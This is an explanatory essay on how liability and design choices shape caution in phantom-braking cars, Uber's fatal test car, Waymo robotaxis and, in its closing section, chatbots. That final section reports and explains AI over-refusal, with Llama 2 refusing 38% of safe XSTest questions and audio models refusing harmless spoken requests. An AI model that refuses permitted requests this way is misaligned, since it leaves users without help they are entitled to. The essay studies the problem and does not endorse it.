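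In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups supporting Tesla argue that a car designed to make emergency stops for objects outside its lane would also brake more often for threats that don't exist, and might be hit from behind. The trade-off is real, but the only evidence they cite for it is a 2019 newspaper article about drivers' complaints.

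Tesla and the business groups also predict that manufacturers will abandon safety features for fear of similar verdicts. So far, though, S&P Global reports that Ford, General Motors and Rivian are extending hands-free Level 2 driving to more models, and it expects such systems to grow much faster than Level 3 through 2030. Carmakers may be waiting for the outcome of the appeal before they cut back, or they may see Tesla's advertising and handling of the data as mistakes they can avoid.

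Mercedes' replacement for Drive Pilot, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can handle city streets and heavy traffic, where Drive Pilot could not operate, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. BMW's newer Level 2 system recognizes traffic lights and changes lanes on the motorway when the driver confirms with a glance. Both manufacturers now offer automation on more difficult roads than before, with the customer responsible for catching its mistakes.

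The different treatment of Level 2 and Level 3 can therefore lead to too much caution in one product and too little in the other. A company may hold back a Level 3 system that would be safe at 95 km/h because it would be responsible for every miss, yet sell a supervised system for city traffic because someone else is usually responsible. Whether selling the supervised system is too bold depends on how well people supervise a car that rarely requires intervention, and McGee's 23 lockouts suggest they may do it poorly.

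There is much less reason to think liability made the Level 3 systems drive more timidly while they were on. S&P Global mentions that they regularly deactivated, which disappointed customers. But the systems were confined to good weather and slow traffic, so they had to hand back control whenever rain started or traffic sped up, and S&P Global gives no count of handovers for other reasons.

High cost and weak demand are probably enough to explain the withdrawals. Liability most likely contributed by making it more expensive to let the systems operate in wider conditions, and few customers had a reason to buy them without that. If Mercedes' planned 81 mph system goes on sale under the present liability rules, the main obstacle was probably the technology and its price.

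## Why do cars brake when nothing is in the way?

Most cars that brake for shadows are ordinary cars with a driver at the wheel. The braking comes from either adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep its distance from traffic ahead, or automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a crash seems imminent. Both rely on imperfect evidence, and emergency braking has only a second or two to act.

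### How the car decides

Carmakers' systems differ in detail but follow broadly the same steps. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast the car is closing on it, while a camera supplies an image. Software then classifies the object, for example as another car or a pedestrian, tracks it, and predicts whether its path will cross the car's.

If the paths cross, the software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car at 80 km/h covers 22.2 meters a second, so a stopped vehicle 47 meters ahead is 2.1 seconds away. The car brakes if the time is short and the software's confidence that the obstacle is real exceeds the braking threshold.

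Waiting usually improves the evidence, because the object looks larger to the camera and the driver may react in the meantime. But the car can't wait forever. If it is traveling at speed v toward a stationary object and can slow at a rate a, it has to start braking when the time to collision is:

t = v / (2a)

A car braking hard on a dry road (about 0.9 g) needs 7 meters to stop from 40 km/h and 28 meters from 80 km/h. Without braking, it would cover those distances in 0.6 and 1.3 seconds. Doubling the speed therefore forces the software to decide from four times as far away, where it is harder to tell a shadow from a real obstacle.

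### Where false alarms come from

Many car radars measure height poorly, so when the road dips or climbs, a bridge or overhead sign can look like something standing in the lane. A steel plate covering roadworks can also return a strong echo. When NHTSA investigated Honda, it asked about road features such as overpasses and construction plates, according to American Honda's reply. Engineers can make the software ignore radar echoes from stationary objects at high speed, but then it may also ignore a stopped fire engine.

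Cameras have trouble with shadows because a single image doesn't measure distance directly. The software has to infer distance from shapes and movement, and the sharp edge of a shadow can resemble the edge of an object.

Sometimes the system detects a real object but wrongly predicts a collision. A car parked on the outside of a bend is straight ahead until the road turns, and a vehicle turning off may clear the lane just in time.

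Removing a sensor can increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how the software had combined the sensors' readings. Suppose a radar and a camera make unrelated errors, and each falsely detects an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes and misses 1 of every 100 real obstacles.

| When the car brakes | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| When the camera alone reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
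| When both sensors report one | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| When either sensor reports one | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

If both sensors had to agree before the car braked, removing the radar would make false alarms a thousand times more common but halve the number of missed hazards. If either sensor could trigger the brakes, removing the radar would reduce false alarms. Both results assume that the sensors' errors are unrelated, which is never entirely true, and engineers can adjust the camera's threshold to compensate. NHTSA found that the timing of some of the Tesla complaints fits the company's switch to cameras alone.

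### The Tesla and Honda investigations

When NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in February 2022, it had 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. By the time it closed the case in June 2026, it had counted 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records. It took no action but did not rule out a defect.

The Honda cases involve emergency braking, while the Tesla case concerned cruise control and related driver assistance. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis, which Carrier Management (2024) describes as a required step before the agency can demand a recall. The agency opened a similar analysis of two other models (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

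| Cars | Number | Reports | Alleged crashes | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Honda software update for some cars, July 2026 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |

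Carrier Management calls the 2,876 reports consumer complaints, but NHTSA had received only 1,294 itself, so the larger figure probably includes reports made to Honda. NHTSA counted 93 CR-V and Accord incidents involving injury.

Tesla had about 39 times as many reports per car as the CR-V and Accord, but no crashes. One likely reason for the lack of crashes is that its cars slowed without stopping and drivers could override them with the accelerator, while emergency braking can be much more forceful. Reporting also differs between companies and over time. Complaints to NHTSA about Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, around the time of a related recall and heavy press coverage. Publicity, rather than more frequent braking, could explain some of that increase.

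Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers had described the braking as normal. But American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers, acknowledges that "software programming issues" may cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. The fix is new software, which takes a technician 0.3 hours to install. Honda calls this a product update, not a safety recall, and the bulletin doesn't cover the later model years in NHTSA's investigation.

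### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, reported that automatic braking had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

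As a rough estimate, if 1 car in 200 would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead each year, automatic braking would prevent about 7,500 of the 15,000 such crashes among 3 million Hondas. NHTSA linked 47 crashes to false braking in the CR-V and Accord over several years. Even if owners reported only 1 in 50 of the crashes caused by false braking, the system would prevent far more crashes than it caused.

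This comparison shows that automatic braking is worth having, but not that Honda chose the right threshold. A slightly higher threshold might have prevented nearly as many crashes with much less false braking. The software update might have raised the threshold, or it might have improved recognition instead.

### The federal braking rule

Nearly all new cars sold in the United States already have automatic braking because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to install it. The promised performance was modest. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS has since introduced harder tests, and many current cars do much better.

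In May 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule on automatic braking. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Most new cars already have automatic braking, so those gains would have to come mainly from making it work better.

The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle in tests at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. In tests at up to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph takes less than 5 meters of hard braking, while stopping from 80 km/h takes about 28 meters. The car therefore has to start braking much earlier than under the 2016 promise.

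Carmakers say the new automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule will cause more false braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the industry's main trade group among the critics. Braking calculations support this claim for current sensors, but better sensors could offset the effect. The carmakers also have a financial reason to object, since their trade group complained that the rule would make cars more expensive.

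eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes two tests for false alarms, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 meters wide, 3.7 meters long and 25 millimeters thick. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 meters apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any deceleration from the driver's own braking.

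Passing these tests would be weak evidence that a car won't phantom-brake in everyday driving. The tests take place in daylight on a dry, uniform track, and the car never passes under a bridge or overhead sign. The 0.25 g limit is equivalent to slowing by about 5.5 mph per second, so a car that lost 10 mph evenly over three seconds, as some Teslas did, would stay below it. A fault that appears once in 10,000 miles would almost certainly not show up in a few passes over a plate.

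The rule generally forbids carmakers from providing a switch that turns off the required braking, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. Drivers will therefore have little choice about false alarms if the braking threshold is set too low.

The rule is due to apply to most new cars from September 1, 2029. The industry's trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold while the government reconsiders the rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, released on November 24, 2026, proposes moving the deadline to September 1, 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The agency says 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers it creates.

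The delay has drawbacks too. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers everyone on the road. If NHTSA's estimate is right and the gains build up as people replace their cars, two years' worth of new cars would lack the better braking for as long as they stay in use. More time would be worthwhile if it let carmakers meet the standard with better sensing instead of a lower threshold for braking.

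### Uber's one-second pause

Uber made the opposite choice with the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, programming it to wait one second before emergency braking. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The accident investigators' report shows that the software was already having problems several seconds before the pause began.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
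|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognized the emergency and began the one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

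Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept failing to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With better tracking, the car could have braked sooner without also braking for more harmless objects.

The pause made the outcome worse. The car was traveling at about 43 mph when it recognized the emergency, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Without the pause, hard braking would probably have reduced the impact speed to around 20 mph, a speed a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

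Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that system active, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and kept Volvo's system on.

Uber had little reason to expect it could avoid paying for such a death, because it operated the car and employed the person behind the wheel. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Yet it had chosen the pause and relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. This is only one case, but it shows that heavy exposure to liability doesn't guarantee a cautious setting.

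### Who pays for a crash from behind

When one car hits another from behind, courts in many American states presume that the rear driver was at fault, usually for following too closely or not paying attention. The rear driver can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the car ahead stopped suddenly for no good reason. In Florida, a jury can then divide the blame between the two drivers.

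Suppose a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it, causing $12,000 of damage. The rear driver will often have trouble proving that software applied the brakes, because the evidence is in the other car. Even if a court would assign 30% of the blame to the braking car's maker, the claim against the maker would be worth only $3,600. Hiring an expert on braking software could easily cost more than that, so the maker will usually pay nothing.

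Carmakers face little liability when a false alarm causes a rear-end crash, because the rear driver is presumed to be at fault. They often face little liability for missed hazards too, since the driver of a car that fails to brake and hits a stopped vehicle is also the rear driver. The carmaker's shares of both costs in the braking formula are therefore small, so we can't tell from the rule on rear-end crashes alone which way liability pushes the threshold.

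The rule may have more effect on what customers want. When a car hits someone, its owner or the owner's insurer usually pays, but when another motorist hits the car from behind, that motorist's insurer usually does. Owners still get jolted and sometimes injured, but they have a financial reason to prefer a car that brakes too readily over one that brakes too late. A carmaker that wanted to please them would lower the threshold for braking even if nobody could sue it.

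### Lawsuits and recalls over false braking

Carmakers sometimes pay for false alarms. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3s because their emergency braking could respond to obstacles that weren't there. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla had withdrawn the update and sent out a fix before it filed the recall. Sending software over the air costs little, but a dealer visit costs more. At an assumed $150 an hour, Honda's 0.3 hours of labor comes to $45 a car, or $45 million for every million cars.

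Owners who haven't crashed can also sue, claiming that the fault made the car worth less than they paid. A $100 loss is too small for one owner to pursue, but across 695,000 cars it would total $69.5 million. Class actions, which combine many similar claims, can therefore make the manufacturer bear considerably more of the cost of false alarms.

Class actions over false braking are difficult to win. Nissan owners in ten states had obtained permission to sue as groups over false emergency braking, but a federal appeals court overturned that permission in November 2024. The court told the trial judge to look more closely at whether the owners' claims had enough in common, including whether software updates had changed the alleged defect. A carmaker that keeps updating its software may therefore be harder to sue this way. Class actions also compensate the owners rather than the drivers behind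 them who had to brake.

### Does liability explain phantom braking?

Most of the known complaints about phantom braking involve cars whose makers leave responsibility with the driver. Tesla requires constant supervision, and the Honda owner's manual page *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* says that braking and steering remain the driver's responsibility. If manufacturer liability were the main cause, phantom braking should be most common in cars whose makers accept responsibility for the driving. The complaints are only weak evidence against the liability explanation, though, because far more of these cars are on the road than Level 3 cars, and nobody has published comparable counts of false braking per mile.

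The timing of complaints about phantom braking in Teslas is more informative. They rose after the company removed radar and fell after it updated the software, with no comparable change in who paid for crashes. If Tesla had reacted to the Benavides verdict in August 2025 by making its cars brake more readily, complaints might have increased. Instead they kept falling, though owners of older cars may have stopped reporting the problem.

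Drivers can still sue carmakers when emergency braking fails, so liability could have some influence on how readily engineers make the system brake. But carmakers are resisting the federal braking rule partly because they expect it to cause more false braking. If they are right, the rule requires more caution than liability had led them to choose.

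## Why do robotaxis hesitate, and what made Waymo's drive more assertively?

A robotaxi can detect its surroundings correctly and still be too cautious, for example by waiting at a junction long after a human driver would have gone. The cause is then in the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, so better sensors won't necessarily help.

### The freezing robot problem

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause explained this kind of hesitation in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper about robots moving through crowds. A simple planner predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. The further ahead it predicts, the more floor each person might occupy. In a dense crowd, the predictions soon cover the whole floor, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops.

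More accurate predictions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If four people are coming down a corridor side by side, the robot has no way through, even if it knows exactly where each of them would walk if it weren't there. People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little, so Trautman and Krause had their planner predict the movements of the robot and the people together, including how people would make room for the robot.

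Trautman and other colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a crowded university cafeteria. A planner that made the more timid assumption, ignoring cooperation, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner.

Mistakes are much more serious in a car. If the software predicts that another driver will give way and the driver doesn't, someone may be hurt. Engineers therefore have to decide how much the software should count on other drivers to cooperate, much as they choose a braking threshold.

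### One merge

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to pull out of a side street into traffic moving at 15 meters a second (54 km/h). It needs six seconds to reach that speed and covers 45 meters meanwhile. The next car on the main road covers 90 meters in the same time, so it gets 45 meters closer, or three seconds of driving. If that car started four seconds away, it ends up one second behind the robotaxi.

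Human drivers often pull out into gaps like that because they expect the driver behind to ease off. The table shows how the wait changes if the planner assumes a less cooperative driver. For simplicity, the cars have no length and arrive at random, one every three seconds on average.

| What the planner assumes about the next driver | Gap it needs | Share of gaps long enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
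| Eases off when the robotaxi pulls out | 4 seconds (60 m) | 26% | 4 seconds |
| Keeps a steady speed | 6 seconds (90 m) | 14% | 13 seconds |
| May speed up to 72 km/h | 9 seconds (135 m) | 5% | 48 seconds |

Both of the longer gaps leave the robotaxi three seconds ahead of the next car once it is up to speed. Requiring a nine-second gap instead of a four-second one makes the average wait 11 times as long. In heavier traffic, with a car every two seconds, the average wait rises from 9 seconds to nearly three minutes.

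Those extra minutes protect against the rare driver who sees a car pull out and accelerates toward it, but they also delay everyone queuing behind the robotaxi.

### Driving to avoid blame

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, proposed a way to decide which dangers a planner may disregard. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), starts from the fact that no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car boxed in on a freeway can't escape another car that swerves into it. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore require only that the car never be to blame for a crash.

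For a car following another, RSS gives this minimum distance:

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² / (2β) − u² / (2γ)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at γ, the hardest braking anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerating at α in the worst case, and then brakes at β or harder. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

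Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². RSS then requires a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters, which is two seconds' driving. If the company instead assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 22 meters. A company's cars can therefore follow RSS exactly and drive either cautiously or assertively, depending on the values the company assumes.

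At a merge, the robotaxi has to leave enough room for the car behind it to respond and brake. If it does and the driver behind hits it anyway, that driver is to blame. The planner therefore no longer has to wait for a gap long enough to protect against someone who deliberately speeds up. The robotaxi must still avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another, and it may not insist on its right of way against a driver who refuses to yield.

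Designing a car to avoid blame can therefore still let it move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended this, since they thought overly defensive cars would confuse other drivers and block traffic. But RSS gives a company much less reason to avoid needless stops. If a robotaxi brakes for nothing and a car that was following too closely hits it, the driver behind is to blame under RSS, and courts usually presume the same.

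A company can also end up paying when its car wasn't at fault, as General Motors did when it settled with the San Francisco motorcyclist. According to the company, its car had started to change lanes, abandoned the change when the gap closed, and was moving back when the car and motorcycle touched. A company that expects to pay in cases like this has a reason to be more cautious than RSS requires. But the wrong kind of extra caution could lead to more abandoned lane changes like this one.

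### Blocked streets and crashes from behind

Most of the evidence on robotaxis blocking traffic consists of reports of incidents, without a count of how often human drivers do the same. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in police reports, city complaints, lawsuits and videos. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Austin city leaders said Waymos had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

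Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may be true, but a useful comparison would count blockages per million miles for robotaxis and for taxis with human drivers, which also break down and double-park. It would also have to include how long each blockage lasted, because a human driver can usually respond when a firefighter shouts at them to move.

Robotaxis also tend to get stuck together, since they run the same software. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because a double solid line kept them from passing it. If 23 human drivers each independently had a 50% chance of crossing the line, the chance that none would cross it is about one in eight million.

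The largest such failure came during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos froze across the city. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. A single check may delay a car by only a few seconds, but when hundreds of cars request one at once, the wait can be long enough to block a street.

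Robotaxis that hesitate might also get hit from behind more often. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues at Waymo listed 18 actual collisions over about six million miles in Arizona, most of them with a safety driver on board. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo.

That share has no human comparison group, and a high share doesn't mean a high rate. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, and in three of them they are hit from behind. A robotaxi that is hit from behind just as often, but has only one other crash per million miles, is hit from behind in 75% of its crashes, compared with 30% for human drivers.

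Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, made the better comparison in 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. No type of crash, including rear-end crashes, was detectably more common for Waymo, though the study could have missed a small increase. The data end in January 2025, before the reports of more assertive driving, so even the earlier, less assertive software doesn't seem to have caused many extra rear-end crashes.

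### Why Waymo made its cars "confidently assertive"

In June 2025 SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers were testing this, partly to make trips quicker. He argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. He also said that the company's data, which SFist had not seen, showed the changes had made the cars safer.

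Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that by December the change was obvious to people in the city. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found them as capable as Uber drivers. A pedestrian disliked it when a car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it.

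Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, told Bindley that making the cars "confidently assertive" was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco. Ludwick thought overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, drivers are supposed to avoid both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic, so Waymo had begun letting its cars cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck. The 23 cars behind the van a year later suggest that Waymo's cars still don't always do this.

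Waymo accepts liability for how its cars drive, so they can't have become more assertive because someone else took over the cost of crashes. The growth of its fleet may be a better explanation. A hesitant car in a fleet of a few dozen mostly delays strangers, but in a fleet of thousands it also delays the company's other cars and annoys city officials whose cooperation the company needs.

The lost business can also be large. If hesitation lengthens a 15-minute trip to 16 minutes, a busy fleet of 4,488 cars, roughly Waymo's size in November 2026, loses the capacity of about 280 cars.

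In the braking formula, this kind of growth raises *b*, the company's share of the cost of false alarms. If that share rises from a quarter to three quarters for a company that pays for all crashes, and the costs are the same as before, its best threshold for braking rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, closer to the efficient 0.2%. The car brakes less readily, which is an improvement in this example, even though the company's liability hasn't changed.

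This explanation fits what Ludwick said about scale, but neither manager discussed liability. The software may also have become better at predicting other drivers, which would let a car take shorter gaps without adding risk. Waymo might have made its cars drive even more assertively if it didn't have to pay for crashes. Still, the change shows that a liable company won't necessarily keep making its cars more cautious.

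Weak enforcement of traffic law may also have contributed to Waymo's more assertive driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because state law didn't let them cite a car without a driver. California changed this in July 2026.

### Passing school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children and stay stopped until it has finished. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. By the time Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles.

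On December 2, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, for reasons it gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

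More assertive driving has some connection to the cars passing school buses, beyond the timing. The feature that sent them past the buses was meant to keep them from obstructing others, which was also one of Ludwick's reasons for more assertive driving. But the feature was older than the August release, and Waymo attributes the fault to the new predictions. By that account, the cars moved because the software misjudged the bus, and even a courteous driver who thought they were blocking a bus might have moved.

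Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026). The fault Waymo described can't easily explain those later incidents unless the fix didn't work. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

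At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. One stop can't show whether Waymos pass school buses more often than people do. Waymo's safety board looked at figures on human drivers before it decided to recall the software, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

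### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It had to stop twice in 2026.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
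| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway rides begin to resume with new software |
| November 5 | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A Waymo tries to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| By November 17 | Waymo suspends freeway rides in its other markets |
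| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the spring incidents may have happened because its cars failed to recognize construction zones, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards, but a slow line of cars next to the cones could be one. So too much caution about one danger can send a car into another. The June software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

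The new software didn't solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or injury. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November, and its cars are staying off freeways for now.

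The other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

Of these incidents, the one on Interstate 280 looks most like assertive driving. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic so debris could be cleared. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitating until officers closed the gap, and then falling back into line.

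Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no ordinary traffic rule covers this situation. Human drivers stay back because they understand why a patrol car is weaving across the lanes. The robotaxi had looked for a way around stopped traffic, which was dangerous here, though it is useful when a delivery truck is blocking the lane.

But neither Waymo nor the state has blamed the incident on the new driving style. There is also no earlier record to compare it with, because Waymo had already made its city driving more assertive by the time it took the public onto freeways. More cars on more kinds of road would probably have produced some new failures even with the old driving style.

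Waymo responded to floods much as it did to closed lanes. On April 20, 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. In the recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stopped operating where and when it thought fast roads were likely to be flooded, while it worked on a better response. This added caution by cutting some trips, but the cars don't drive any more timidly on the rest.

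### How regulators set the limits

California's ban took effect six days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame, whereas the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, so the road workers the cars endangered had no practical way to make Waymo pay for the risk. Waymo's willingness to pay for crashes gives it a reason to prevent such incidents only to the extent that it expects one to end in a crash.

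Courts may have had more influence than the public can see. Waymo could have changed its software because of a confidential settlement or its lawyers' advice. Maxwell also mentions a pending lawsuit by a cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane. But most of the changes with a documented cause followed recalls, investigations and the ban.

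Regulators can also be too cautious, for the same reason a company can. Officials would face harsh criticism if a robotaxi killed a road worker, but very little if thousands of passengers had slower trips. It is hard to judge whether California's freeway ban goes too far without knowing how many freeway miles Waymo drove between its 11 incidents in October and November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. That condition is reasonable because it rewards better recognition of closed lanes rather than more cautious driving in general.

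Waymo went further than California required when it suspended freeway rides in other states. The company said it was putting safety first while it evaluated its performance. Fear of liability could have contributed, because California had just called these operations an "imminent hazard". If Waymo had continued the rides in other states and killed a road worker, that phrase would have been powerful evidence for punitive damages.

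## Do chatbots refuse harmless requests because their makers fear lawsuits?

Chatbots were refusing harmless requests more than a year before Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, in one of the first prominent lawsuits over a user's death. Such lawsuits can't have started the refusals, though fear of them might have contributed, and the lawsuits may have made the refusals harder to eliminate. The way companies train their models explains much of the behavior.

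### How training produces refusals

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will help with a dangerous request as readily as with a harmless one. The developer then trains it on example conversations, some of which end in a refusal. Next, the model writes many answers, a grading system scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often a second model, called a reward model, trained to predict which answers human raters prefer.

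Training examples can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose 1,000 of the training requests contain the word "kill" and 950 of them are dangerous. A model that refuses whenever the word appears will be right 95% of the time without learning to tell murder from "killing" a frozen computer program. Among real users, perhaps 980 in 1,000 such requests are harmless, so the same rule would be wrong 98% of the time.

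*XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal, traced the problem to oversensitivity to particular words. It has 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. It also dismissed "how to blow up a balloon" as meaningless, though another version of the model answered it.

Models that take spoken requests have a similar weakness. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests them with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the audio model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of these. Refusals fell across all the models when the testers added a written description of the background. The models had apparently missed the context that made the requests harmless, which is closer to a sensing problem than to deliberate caution.

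Grading can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. If a helpful answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a dangerous answer −10, the model scores best by refusing whenever the chance that its answer is dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 1 in 21, or about 5%.

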